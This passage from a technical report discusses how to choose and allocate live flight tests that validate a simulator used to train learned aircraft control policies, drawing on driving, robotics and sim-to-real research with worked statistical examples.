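2. Cut the runs into segments of a few seconds. Sort the segments into manoeuvre types, using variables that affect the simulator's error, such as angle of attack, sideslip and the size of the commands.
3. Score each type by the share of time the policy spends in it, by how much the simulator's error probably varies from one test point to the next, and by the harm an error there could do.
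4. Remove whatever the crew cannot fly, or cannot fly safely, and record how much of the policy's time it accounts for.
5. Divide the test points among the remaining types in proportion to the product of the scores, with a minimum of two or three points each.
6. Fly a first batch, revise the scores and divide the remaining points again.

Narrow types are better in principle, but 40 test points are enough for only about six types, since estimating how much the errors vary takes at least two points per type. Test pilots can help set the boundaries between types. A crew can brief and fly "a hard, nose-high turn at low speed" more easily than a maneuver defined by a cluster of numbers.

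The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends sequential testing, in which each round builds on earlier results. It also describes software that searches a simulation for places where the output changes rapidly, and suggests using those places to choose live tests. Such a place may deserve its own type even if the policy spends little time there, because a small simulator error could change the outcome.

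Removing a type that takes up 3 percent of the policy's time would limit the flights to validating the simulator for at most the other 97 percent. The crew can sometimes fly a dangerous manoeuvre at a higher altitude instead, but the aircraft responds differently in thinner air, so engineers have to argue that the simulator's error would be similar lower down.

### Dividing 40 points among three types

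Suppose a team wants to know how well its simulator predicts the height an aircraft loses in a manoeuvre. The policy spends 70 percent of its time in gentle flight, 25 percent in hard turns and 5 percent near the stall. The standard deviation of the simulator's error is 50 feet in gentle flight, 200 feet in hard turns and 800 feet near the stall.

If w is a type's share of the policy's time, σ the spread of its errors and n its number of test points, the variance of the estimated mean error is

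Σ w²σ²/n.

For a fixed total number of points, this is smallest when n is proportional to wσ, a rule called *Neyman allocation* after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. Here the values of wσ are 0.035, 0.050 and 0.040, so the types should get 28, 40 and 32 percent of the points.

| | Gentle flight | Hard turns | Near the stall | Variance of the mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points by share of time | 28 | 10 | 2 | 0.00109 |
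| Points by share × spread | 11 | 16 | 13 | 0.00039 |
| Equal split | 13 | 13 | 14 | 0.00040 |

Allocating by share and spread cuts the variance by 64 percent compared with allocating by share alone, which lowers the standard error from 33 feet to 20. Allocating by share alone would take about 112 flights to reach 20 feet. It puts only two points near the stall, and that type contributes 73 percent of the variance even though the policy spends 5 percent of its time there.

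The team has to weight each type's average error by the share of time the policy spends in that type of state. A plain average of the 40 results would give the near-stall points a third of the total weight instead of a twentieth.

An equal split does almost as well in this example and requires no knowledge of the spreads. With two groups, its variance is at most twice the smallest possible, as *When and How to Pilot* (2026) shows for experiments that compare two treatments. With three manoeuvre types, its variance is at most three times the smallest possible. The worst case occurs when one type accounts for nearly all the uncertainty, so an equal split is a sensible start for a team that does not know which type that is.

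The mean error may not matter most. If an error near the stall could destroy the aircraft, the team might give that type three times the weight, which changes the allocation to 7, 10 and 23. This weight is a judgement about harm, and the team should state it openly. The number of points also limits what the team can learn about rare events. If none of 13 independent near-stall runs ends in a loss of control, the true rate could still be up to 21 percent, with 95 percent confidence, compared with up to 78 percent after two such runs.

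### Guessing the spreads

The ideal allocation depends on the spreads, which nobody knows before the flights, so *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) calls it infeasible. Engineers can make a first guess at the spreads from errors in existing recordings or from disagreement between randomized versions of the simulator, though disagreement can't reveal errors that all the versions share.

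A poor guess can still be useful. If the team in the example had guessed 0.20 near the stall instead of 0.80, it would have allocated 15, 21 and 4 points. The variance would be about 0.0006, which is 50 percent higher than the lowest possible but still 45 percent lower than with allocation by share.

The first batch of flights can improve the guess of the spread, but estimates from small batches are unreliable. With three points from a normal distribution, the estimated spread has a 22 percent chance of being less than half the true one. With five points, the chance is 9 percent. A team that trusted an estimate that was low by chance would send no more flights to the type that most needed them.

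*TS-Neyman* (2026), a method for allocating samples one at a time, addresses this. One more point in a type reduces the variance by

w²σ²/(n(n + 1)).

With 28, 10 and 2 points already flown, an extra point near the stall would be worth about 12 times as much as one in hard turns. The method draws σ at random from the values that the data still allow, rather than using a single estimate. A type with few points has a wide range of plausible spreads, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another test. The paper proves that the allocation approaches the ideal as samples accumulate, but 40 flights may be too few for that result to apply.

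The first batch can stay in the final estimate, as *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026) notes for a similar two-stage scheme in quantum computing. That holds only while the simulator stays the same. If engineers correct it after the first batch, they have to recalculate all the earlier errors, and the simulator's errors will be smaller on the flights used for the correction than on new ones.

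*Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a planner that revises the test plan during a flight, choosing the next manoeuvre to refine an aerodynamic model. Its developers have so far tried it in the X-Plane flight simulator, with a pilot flying ten manoeuvres per sortie.

### Spreading points evenly instead

A *space-filling design* spreads test points as evenly as possible over the planned envelope, regardless of which states the policy visits. One common version, the Latin hypercube, divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are tests and places one test in each slice.

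Spreading test points evenly over the envelope wastes most of them if the policy uses only a small part of it. If there are six factors and the policy stays within half of each one's range, it occupies 1/64 of the envelope, so on average fewer than one of 40 points will fall where the policy flies. Adding points doesn't help much, since there could easily be billions or trillions of combinations of conditions, according to the Department of Defense.

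Evenly spaced test points are better when there is no finished policy yet, when several policies will share the simulator, or when the developers expect to retrain. They also offer some protection if the simulator mispredicts where the policy goes, since they may include near-stall points that a policy-based plan would leave out. If the simulator's error changes smoothly and there are only two or three factors, engineers can interpolate between the points to map the error over the whole envelope.

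For a finished policy with dozens of possible factors, most of the live test points should come from states the policy reaches in simulation. A team can still keep a few for states just outside that set, which the real aircraft might enter. Coverage measures can help find those states.

### Simulated failures on a test track

The best published test of whether simulated failures recur in reality comes from driving. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) had a self-driving car turn right while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They varied the pedestrian's starting time, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the pause. They counted a case as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's, which happened in 2 percent of 1,294 simulated cases.

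The team took seven cases to a test track and ran each several times, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe cases all around | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five recurring failures was a collision. Failures in a random 2 percent of cases would have been hard to find on the track alone, so the simulator clearly helped. With only eight runs, though, the true recurrence rate could be anywhere from about 24 to 91 percent.

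In the case that was safe in simulation but failed on the track, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, while the real car came within 1.94 metres. The risk was not apparent from the simulated distance, which was larger than in one of the cases with safe neighbours. The team had chosen the case because similar timings had led to failures in simulation. This is only one run, but it supports placing some test points near simulated failures as well as on them.

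These runs cannot establish how often the car is unsafe overall. Fremont and colleagues spent a third of their runs on 2 percent of the simulated cases, which was right for confirming failures but left only five runs in the most clearly safe region. Five safe runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 percent. A team that wants to confirm failures and also estimate the overall failure rate has to plan enough runs for each.

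The team also replayed the track data to find out why the car had failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, the planning software was at fault, mostly because it alternated between yielding and overtaking. The same software ran in the simulator and on the track, which may be why the failures recurred so often.

### Learning which behaviours transfer

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, used a few robot trials to learn where a simulator could be trusted. Their four-legged robot had a controller with only two adjustable numbers. The best gait found in simulation covered an average of 1.29 metres in ten seconds there, but only 0.41 metres on the robot. They then tried 5,500 settings on the real robot and found that many gaits worked well both there and in simulation. The optimizer had selected other gaits that depended on badly simulated foot contacts.

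Their method gives each simulated gait a second score, which predicts how closely the robot would follow the simulated path. The software calculates this score by comparing the distance the simulated robot covers, its average height and its final heading with those of gaits already tried on the robot. It looks for gaits that do well on both scores. Every 20 generations, the team tested the candidate that differed most from the rest on the robot and updated the predictions.

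About ten robot trials were enough to find gaits that performed similarly in simulation and reality. On the robot, these gaits outperformed those from every other method tried, including optimization directly on the robot with 20 trials. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports one such gait that covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 in reality. The best possible gait covered about 1.5 metres, so the method gave up some performance to get this agreement.

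Testing the most unusual candidate worked partly because the search had already concentrated on promising gaits. Within each manoeuvre type, a flight team could similarly fly the segments least like those it has flown before. But a two-parameter gait is far simpler than a neural network flying a fighter, and poor control has much less serious consequences in a walking robot than in an aircraft.

### Tests that reveal the most about the simulator

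The tests so far follow the policy or candidates for it. Another approach is to choose whatever motion best reveals the simulator's unknown parameters. An earlier section gave the example of a pilot whose pull u was always half the speed deviation v, so that nobody could separate the effects α and β in the response αv + βu. If the noise has variance σ², the variances of unbiased estimates of α and β must add up to at least

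σ²(Σv² + Σu²)/(Σv²Σu² − (Σuv)²).

When u = 0.5v, the denominator is zero, so no number of flights is enough. Varying u and v independently makes the denominator large. This limit generalizes to the inverse of the *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the data depend on the unknown parameters.

In *ASID*, Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) trained a robot policy to maximize this information across many simulated versions of a task. They ran it once on the real robot, used the recording to correct the simulator's parameters, and then trained a new policy for the task itself. The robot balanced a rod with an unknown weight distribution in 6 of 9 attempts, compared with 0 of 9 for a policy trained by domain randomization. It slid a puck into a target zone in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10.

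The comparison policies had no real data, so these trials don't show that the improvement came from choosing the motion carefully. Better evidence comes from a simulated experiment in which the robot had to strike a ball to a target. It succeeded 28 percent of the time after targeted exploration and 11 percent after random exploration. The method assumes that some setting of the parameters matches reality, so it is presumably not designed to find a missing delay or a table with the wrong sign.

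Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* that data from the task policy can be the wrong data to collect. They prove that in some problems, if a learner runs the simulator's best policy with occasional random actions, the number of real runs it needs grows exponentially with run length. Policies trained to explore can avoid this exponential growth if the simulator is accurate enough. In a puck-pushing task on a real robot arm, learning from exploratory policies succeeded in 6 of 6 trials, while standard transfer succeeded in none.

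This objection applies more to improving a policy than to validating a simulator for one. Data from a policy that always misses the puck accurately shows that the policy fails, but shows almost nothing about how the puck slides. A team that plans to retrain should therefore use some of its flights for exploratory manoeuvres. The team probably can't copy the method exactly, because the version with the proof takes random actions after the exploratory policy has finished, and no crew would accept that near the stall.

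### Two J-turns in a car park

Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, used simulation to choose tests for the J-turn, a manoeuvre that is dangerous to get wrong. The car reverses, spins 180 degrees and drives on in the same direction of travel. The controller had a reported success rate of 90.11 percent under its training conditions. When the team ran it in all 1,152 combinations of six factors, only 16.9 percent of the trials succeeded, meaning the car had turned to within 10 degrees of 180 and had stopped spinning and sliding.

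Those two figures measure different things. The grid gave every combination equal weight, as a space-filling design does, and two of its factors were the speed and heading at which the controller switches from one phase to the next, so varying them changed the controller itself. Half of the 12 combinations of these settings never succeeded, while the best succeeded 56 percent of the time. Every trial that began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road also failed, probably because the suspension was still settling, which would rarely matter on a real road. The 16.9 percent is the success rate across the grid, and the rate on real roads would depend on how often the controller met each condition.

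The team also tested a search that needs fewer trials. It starts with extreme combinations, looks for the boundary between success and failure, and then traces the successful regions. When the team replayed it on the recorded results, it found 181 of the 195 successes in 631 trials. It missed the other 14, which lay in two small regions that none of its probes hit. Such a search therefore saves simulation time but may overlook a small region of unusual behaviour.

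The real car performed two J-turns at about 6 metres per second, in a region where simulation predicted success. It turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, so both passed, the second by less than a degree. The peak sideslip also matched the simulation well, but the simulated car's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times that of the real one. Despite this, the simulated car rolled only about a tenth as much. The team suspects that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

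Two runs were enough to reveal that defect because it was so large. They are weak evidence that the safe region is reliable, since two successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78 percent. Testing only where the simulator predicts safety also can't show whether its predicted failures are real. The force error makes these limitations more serious, because the team chose a region where the simulated car was not expected to approach its dynamic limits, and the simulator calculates those limits partly from forces and roll.

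### Reaching the planned state

A crew can set up a speed and an altitude, but can't as easily set up a state that the policy may pass through for only half a second, such as 22 degrees angle of attack with 15 degrees of sideslip. The simplest way to test such a state is to start the policy earlier, from conditions that often lead there in simulation. If 30 percent of runs from a start reach near-stall states, getting 13 near-stall results will take about 43 runs, more than the whole budget in the example. The team should therefore look for starts that are more likely to lead to near-stall states, and classify each run by the states it reached.

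A pilot can also fly the aircraft close to the desired state and then hand control to the policy. This is quicker, but the flight control computer's memory will differ from what it would have been if the policy had flown there.

Fremont and colleagues wanted a pedestrian dummy to start moving when the car was a certain distance away, but their equipment could not do this and starting it by eye was inaccurate. Instead, they timed the dummy's start from when the car began to move, using a countdown. They also passed over some simulated failures with long delays because these were harder to reproduce. Even then, eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs.

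One run can supply data for several manoeuvre types, so the same number of runs can cover more of them, but segments from the same run are weaker evidence than segments from separate flights.

### Building up to severe points

Flight testers normally begin with mild manoeuvres and make them more severe in steps. In the near-stall type, for example, they might fly to 15 degrees angle of attack, then 18, then 21, taking each new step only if the simulator predicted the last one well enough. This conflicts with the allocation rule, which would send early flights to the most uncertain type. A workable compromise is to fly every type in the first batch, but only at its milder end.

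A build-up can also create false patterns. An aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter during a flight, so if the crew always flies the severe points last, engineers can't tell the effect of severity from the effect of weight. Repeating one mild point at the end of the flight lets them separate the two. If the team stops at 18 degrees because of a bad result, it shouldn't use the average of the milder points to describe the whole type, because the states beyond 18 degrees remain untested.

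### Runs that end early

Safety rules may prevent live testing in some of the states the policy reaches. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes test aircraft, including the X-62A, whose safety systems confine experiments to part of the aircraft's full envelope. The X-62A's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes strict criteria for ending its AI dogfights, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. A safety pilot can also take over at any time.

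These rules protect the crew but *censor* the data. The team learns that a run was heading towards a limit, but not how it would have ended. The missing outcomes are often the worst ones. Suppose that near the stall, the real aircraft loses on average 600 feet more altitude than the simulator predicts, with a standard deviation of 800 feet, and the pilot ends any run in which the extra loss reaches 1,000 feet. If the extra loss is normally distributed, the pilot ends about three runs in ten.

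| Treatment of the runs that ended early | Estimated average error |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 190 feet |
| Count each as exactly 1,000 feet | 440 feet |
| True value | 600 feet |

Leaving them out also reduces the apparent spread from 800 feet to about 560. The allocation rule would then assign fewer test points to the type that had caused the most trouble.

Engineers can do better by treating each interrupted run as an error of at least 1,000 feet. They look for the mean μ and standard deviation σ that make all the results most probable together. A completed run contributes the usual normal density, and an interrupted one contributes

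1 − Φ((1,000 − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The answer depends on the assumed shape of the distribution beyond 1,000 feet, where there are no data. It also requires a known limit. Pilots often act on a feeling that something is about to go wrong, so they should record why they took over and what they expected to happen.

A simpler check is to program the same limits into the simulator and compare how often runs end early. If 2 percent end early in simulation and 30 percent in flight, the simulator is wrong about something important, even if the completed runs match. Testers can also still use the part of a run before the takeover to compare the simulator's response to each command with the aircraft's.

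A pilot may interrupt a run that was about to succeed. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports six flights in which a learned controller steered a small aircraft at a stationary virtual target. In two of them, the pilot switched modes just before the aircraft reached the target. Onboard video showed the aircraft passing through the target moments later without any stick input. Counting those runs as misses would have understated the policy's performance, but they weren't full successes either, because the policy was no longer in control when the aircraft reached the target.

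An automatic safety system can change a test run without ending it. The system that Singletary and colleagues tested on the X-62A blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. It completed all 14 test points in September 2024, including ones where pilots deliberately tried to break its limits. If a similar system protected a learned policy, the aircraft might finish a manoeuvre that the policy would have failed on its own. Engineers would need to record both the policy's command and the one that reached the aircraft, and include the safety system in the simulator.

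### Points kept for the final check

Engineers often use each batch of flights to correct the simulator, so those flights cannot serve as its final test. The team should therefore set aside some test points from the simulated rollouts before the first flight, and fly them only after freezing both the policy and the simulator.

If the team in the example reserves 10 of its 40 points, it can divide the other 30 into 8, 12 and 10, and the reserved points in similar proportions into 3, 4 and 3. The standard error then rises only modestly, from 20 feet to 23. Ten points are a weak check, because the simulator's error could be acceptable in all of them and still be unacceptable in up to 26 percent of such tests. But they can reveal that engineers have fitted the simulator too closely to the earlier flights.

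The same rule applies to choosing a policy. Developers usually end up with many saved versions that score about equally well in simulation, and *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) describes choosing among them as mostly trial and error between the simulator and the real robot. The flights used to choose a policy will tend to overstate its performance, just as simulated comparisons do, so engineers have to fly the reserved points after making the choice. If they change the simulator because of the result at a reserved point, that point has become part of building the model, and they need a new one to replace it.

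## Extending the validated region or keeping the policy inside it

When a policy spends time in states where the simulator is wrong or untested, its developers can collect data there and correct the simulator, or they can retrain the policy to stay where the simulator is known to be accurate. Either way they end up with a new policy, which may visit different states, so the region that needs validating can change each time.

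Developers who choose to correct the simulator enter a loop:

1. Train a policy in the current simulator.
2. Fly the policy and record what happens.
3. Correct the simulator with the recordings.
4. Retrain the policy in the corrected simulator and return to step 2.

The loop has settled when retraining hardly changes the policy, so that flights of the last policy also cover the states the next one will visit. Some loops never settle, and others settle on a poor policy.

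### Identification for control

Control engineers studied this loop in the 1990s. The usual aim of *system identification*, their term for fitting a model to measurements, had been a model that was accurate overall. In a review of that decade's research, Gevers instead describes the model as only a tool for designing a controller, so engineers should tune its accuracy to the needs of the design. Those needs depend on the controller, but engineers need a model to design the controller, so they began to alternate between improving the model and redesigning the controller.

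Alternating works better in small steps. In the earlier textbook example, the loop with the real system P₂ became unstable at a gain of about 0.84, while the loop with the simulator P₁ was stable at any gain. Engineers who jumped from a gain of 0.2 to 1 would make the real loop unstable. If they stopped at 0.4, the real output would overshoot its target by about half. The simulated output never overshoots, so they would see that the model was wrong and could correct it before raising the gain further.

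Gevers adds that this research led to methods that need no model, in which engineers tune the controller's parameters through repeated experiments on the real system. This is practical for a controller with a few parameters, but tuning a neural network trained on billions of simulated missions this way would take far too many flights.

### A guarantee for the loop

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the engineers' practice into an algorithm with a performance guarantee. The guarantee is "agnostic" in that it doesn't assume, as earlier ones did, that one of the candidate models is exactly right.

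They first show why a single batch of data isn't enough. Suppose a team fits a model to one batch, finds the best policy in that model, and compares it with some reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the learned policy falls short of the reference in reality by at most

(c_learned + c_reference)/2 × γ/(1 − γ)² × average error on the data,

where each c is a policy's largest density ratio against the data, and the error is twice the total variation. In the two-region example, the average error is 0.006 on this scale and the multiplier is 90. If both policies fly as the data were collected, both ratios are 1 and the limit is 0.54 on a scale of 10. If the learned policy spends 40 percent of its time near the stall, its ratio is 40 and the limit rises to 11, which is more than the whole scale.

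The reference policy's ratio is unavoidable, since nobody can expect to match a policy that flies mostly where there are no data. The learned policy's ratio is the main problem because it is unknown in advance, and training tends to make it large by steering the policy towards states where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

Their algorithm removes that ratio from the guarantee. In each round, half of the new transitions come from running the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's flights. The algorithm adds them to the earlier data, fits a new model to all of it and finds a new policy. This leads to a nearly optimal policy if some candidate model fits the collected data well and the exploration data cover what a good policy does. The exploration half matters because the current policy may have stopped using a good manoeuvre, and without fresh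 data on that manoeuvre, the model could keep underestimating how well it works.

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on aerobatics with a simulated helicopter. A flight team could not follow the method exactly with a real aircraft, because the algorithm draws separate states and actions from the exploration source, and an aircraft can't start in an arbitrary state.

### When the loop settles

An invented example shows how the loop can fail to settle. A policy chooses between a gentle pull of 1 unit and a hard pull of 2. The real turn rates are 1.0 and 1.2, because the wing begins to stall in the hard pull. The hard pull also costs 0.7 in lost speed, so the real scores are 1.0 and 0.5. The simulator leaves out the stall and computes the turn rate as θ times the pull. Engineers fit θ by least squares.

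| Data used to fit θ | θ | Simulated score, gentle | Simulated score, hard | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle pulls only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 | Hard |
| Hard pulls only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Gentle |
| Equal amounts of both | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 | Gentle |

If the engineers use only the latest flights, the policy alternates between the two pulls forever. If they keep all the flights, the simulator's θ settles near 0.70, where the two pulls score the same in simulation. But the policy still switches between them, pulling gently in about 57 percent of rounds.

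Adding a term for the stall lets the simulator fit both pulls exactly, and the policy then stays with the gentle one. So if a policy keeps switching after many rounds, the simulator's equations may be missing something. Until the engineers find out what, they can rely on the real scores and fly the gentle pull.

### A game against an error-seeking policy

The loop so far collects data wherever the reward leads the policy. Dann and colleagues propose sending a policy to look for the simulator's errors instead. They describe this as a game in which one player chooses the simulator and the other chooses a policy. The policy player wants the largest possible gap between real and simulated performance, and the simulator player wants to make that largest gap small:

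min over simulators, max over policies, of |J_real(π) − J_sim(π)|.

Ordinary training mainly exposes errors that make a policy look good. This formula takes the absolute value, so errors of either sign count, and the policy player is also rewarded for trying the underrated push from the earlier example.

Nobody can solve the game directly, because that would require knowing the real performance of every policy. Dann and colleagues therefore define an *Error-MDP*, a Markov decision process (MDP) with the real system's states, actions and transitions. Its reward at each step is the one-step error, which is the distance between the real and simulated next states. A policy earns a high score by reaching states where the simulator is wrong and staying there. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train such a policy.

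If J_err(π) is a policy's total discounted reward in the Error-MDP, then

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ γ × L × J_err(π),

where L is again the most that the simulated value can change per unit of distance. Suppose L is 0.5 per degree of angle of attack, γ is 0.9, and no policy can accumulate more than 0.3 degrees of discounted error. Then no policy's simulated score is wrong by more than 0.135.

The paper calls this relation a duality and describes the two problems as formally equivalent, but the theorem proves only an upper bound. A policy can collect large errors that cancel or don't affect its score. So the worst policy in the Error-MDP may not be the one whose score is most wrong.

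#### What converges

The convergence result concerns a slightly different game, in which the second player chooses how to distribute samples over states and actions and pays a penalty for straying too far from a standard distribution. A player's *regret* is how much worse it has done than with the best single choice in hindsight. After T rounds, the average simulator and the average sampling distribution are within

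(simulator player's regret + sampling player's regret)/T

of an equilibrium. If each regret grows as √T, this distance is 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000.

The guarantee applies to averages over all rounds, so the latest simulator could still be changing. The example of the two pulls was similar, in that θ settled while the policy kept switching. The proof also requires players with low regret, which gradient training of neural networks doesn't ensure. A large error can also remain at equilibrium, since no amount of sampling will produce a stall in a simulator whose equations can't represent one.

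#### The reported gains

Dann and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, starting with data that mostly avoided sensitive conditions such as ground contact and joint limits. The table shows the resulting prediction errors.

| Task | All states, standard training | All states, new method | Sensitive states, standard training | Sensitive states, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
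| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

The error in sensitive states fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, the average error rose, which the paper attributes to the model's capacity shifting towards the critical states. The standard model had only the initial data, while the new method kept collecting more from difficult states, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen samples would have shown how much.

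In a second, fairer experiment, two methods each collected a million steps from the "real" system, which was itself a simulator. One used a policy trained to seek reward, and the other used a policy trained to seek errors in the simulator as well. New policies trained only in the second method's simulator came close to the best possible real performance on all four tasks, while those trained in the first method's simulator failed on three. According to the implementation notes, the second method's final simulator was fitted by ordinary likelihood to the data its error-seeking policy had collected, so the choice of data probably explains most of this gain.

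The method is hard to use on an aircraft. A million steps at 50 per second takes over five and a half hours of flight, partly in states the policy seeks out because the predictions there are bad. Dann and colleagues add some of the task's own reward, since a policy rewarded only for finding prediction errors might keep returning to the chaotic motion of a robot that has already fallen. Adding task reward would keep an aircraft closer to useful flight but wouldn't make it safe. A flight team could instead run the error-seeking policy entirely in simulation, rewarding it for reaching states where several plausible simulators disagree, and consider those states when allocating live test points.

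### Repairs with the policy's own runs

Robotics teams usually correct the simulator only around the states their current policy visits. Many use a *residual model*, a learned correction that they add to the simulator without changing its equations.

Kaufmann and colleagues did this for Swift, an autonomous racing drone that beat three human champions in races reported in 2023. They flew a policy trained in simulation and tracked the drone with motion-capture cameras. They used data from these flights to fit one residual model to errors in the drone's estimate of its own position and motion, and another to errors in the simulated dynamics. They then continued training the policy with both corrections.

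ASAP, a 2025 method for humanoid robots, corrects the commands instead. If a real joint moves less than the simulated one, the correction reduces the command that reaches the simulated joint. A policy retrained with this correction learns to send larger commands, and the team removes the correction before running the policy on the robot. The team fits the correction by comparing real and simulated motion moment by moment, which may require motion capture.

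In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) run the policy on the robot and in the simulator under the same commands, then compare the overall distributions of joint positions, joint velocities and policy actions. This requires neither cameras nor matching the two runs moment by moment. For each joint, they sort the real and simulated readings, pair them in order and average the differences. For example, real readings of 11, 13 and 18 degrees and simulated readings of 10, 12 and 14 give a distance of 2 degrees. A search program then adjusts the simulator to reduce the sum of these distances.

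Their main correction is a small neural network for each joint that adds a torque to the simulated motor. They fitted these networks to 64 four-second runs of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. In one test, with a spring tied to a rear leg, the original policy drifted more than 2 metres off course in some four-second trials and failed completely when told to walk to one side at 1 metre per second. After one round of correction and retraining, the policy could walk in that direction, and the worst drift was about half a metre. The data had contained no successful walking to that side at full speed, so the correction helped somewhat beyond the recorded states.

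In a second test, the unmodified robot walked on its hind legs. Its forward drift during one sideways command fell from 1.2 to 0.2 metres, but its drift while turning in one direction rose from almost nothing to about 0.25 metres. Dao and Fern measured drift by hand to within about 5 centimetres and report one figure per command, so it is unclear how much of these changes is due to chance. They also completed only one round of the loop on each robot set-up, so it is unclear whether the results would settle over further rounds.

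The form of the correction matters. In simulated tests, changing only friction and motor inertia failed badly when the true difference was a spring. When the true difference was friction and inertia, the neural networks gave no benefit. Networks fitted to one-step errors produced strange outputs over longer runs, so the retrained policies performed worse than the original.

Comparing each joint separately also misses differences in how the joints move together, the same weakness as checking speed and pull separately in the earlier example. Dao and Fern argue that how the joints move together depends mostly on the robot's build and controller, and so changes little under the corrections they consider. That argument would need checking for an aircraft near a stall.

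The method failed on Digit, a humanoid robot that fell whenever it tried to walk backwards. The recordings contained no valid backward walking, and the search couldn't find a correction that reproduced the fall. Policies retrained in the adapted simulator fell in the same way. Adding the falls to the data wouldn't have helped much, because a robot can fall in many ways and a simulator can reproduce a fall for the wrong reason. The loop therefore needs a first policy that runs long enough to produce useful data. An aircraft whose safety system ends every run before the stall would have the same problem.

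### Penalizing uncertain states

When developers can't collect more data, they can train the policy to avoid states where the simulator is doubtful. Two methods published in 2020, MOPO and MOReL, do this for simulators learned from a fixed set of recordings. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

r(s,a) − λu(s,a),

where u estimates the simulator's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. The estimate comes from an *ensemble*, several models trained separately on the same data. MOReL draws a hard line instead. If the models in its ensemble disagree by more than a threshold, the simulated run ends with a large negative reward.

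The simulation lemma implies that if u is never smaller than the total variation error and λ is γ/(1 − γ), a policy's penalized score can't exceed its real score. Training can then no longer gain from the simulator's errors. The resulting policy falls short of any other policy by at most twice that other policy's total penalty. This bound is useful only when the other policy stays near the data.

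In the two-region example with γ = 0.9, λ is 9. The penalty is 0.009 per step in ordinary flight and 1.8 per step near the stall, which is more than the largest possible reward. Suppose one policy is near the stall 40 percent of the time and scores 8.2 in simulation and 8.0 in reality, while another stays in ordinary flight and scores 6.0 in both.

| | Real score | Penalized score, λ = 9 | Penalized score, λ = 1 |
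|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the near-stall region | 8.0 | 0.95 | 7.39 |
| Stays in ordinary flight | 6.0 | 5.91 | 5.99 |

With the full penalty, training chooses the second policy and gives up 2 points of real performance to guard against an error that was only 0.2. With λ = 1 it chooses the better policy, but the guarantee no longer holds. If the first policy's real score had been 3.0, which is within the simulator's possible error, training would have made the same choice and lost 3 points. Developers can't tell these cases apart without real data from near the stall.

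All of this assumes that u is right. Models trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. If every simulator in an ensemble holds the last value of its aerodynamic table past the end of the table, they will all agree there and the penalty will be zero. Training also pushes the policy towards flaws in u, because the policy gains most where the simulator is too favourable and the penalty is too small.

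An estimate that is too high can make the policy needlessly cautious. If u includes gusts as uncertainty, the policy will avoid rough air even where the simulator reproduces gusts correctly. A penalty also doesn't guarantee a usable policy, as the ANYmal audit showed.

Developers can test u on held-out flights, as they can coverage measures. But they can't test u where they have no flight data, which is where the penalty matters most.

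Dann and colleagues call such methods passive because they avoid doubtful regions without collecting data there. A penalized policy stays out of those regions, so its flights provide no new data about them and the penalty remains. To expand the validated region, developers can train the policy they intend to use with the uncertainty penalty and fly separate, carefully limited tests in the states it avoids.

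### Errors at actions the policy never tries

Even when the loop has settled and the simulator matches every flight, data from the policy's own runs don't show what would have happened under other actions. Parikh and colleagues explain this with the example of a store that sells out. Suppose the store orders 20 loaves a day because its simulator was calibrated when customers wanted 20. Demand then rises to 35. The store still sells 20, as the simulator predicts, so every recalibration confirms the prediction. The sales records don't show that the store could have sold 35.

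The same problem occurs in flight when the simulator underestimates how well the push works. The policy never pushes, so its flights don't correct the error, and retraining keeps producing the same policy, which uses the wrong manoeuvre.

The cost of never trying a new action can grow quickly. Parikh and colleagues constructed an example in which an untried action improves by a fixed amount each period the operator keeps using the old one. An operator who knew this would do best to switch halfway through the time remaining after the two actions become equally good. If the untried action's daily return rises by 1 dollar each day and 100 days remain after that point, switching after 50 days earns an extra 50 dollars a day for 50 days, or 2,500 dollars. With 200 days remaining, the extra is 10,000 dollars. An operator who recalibrates only from current results never switches, however often they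 recalibrate.

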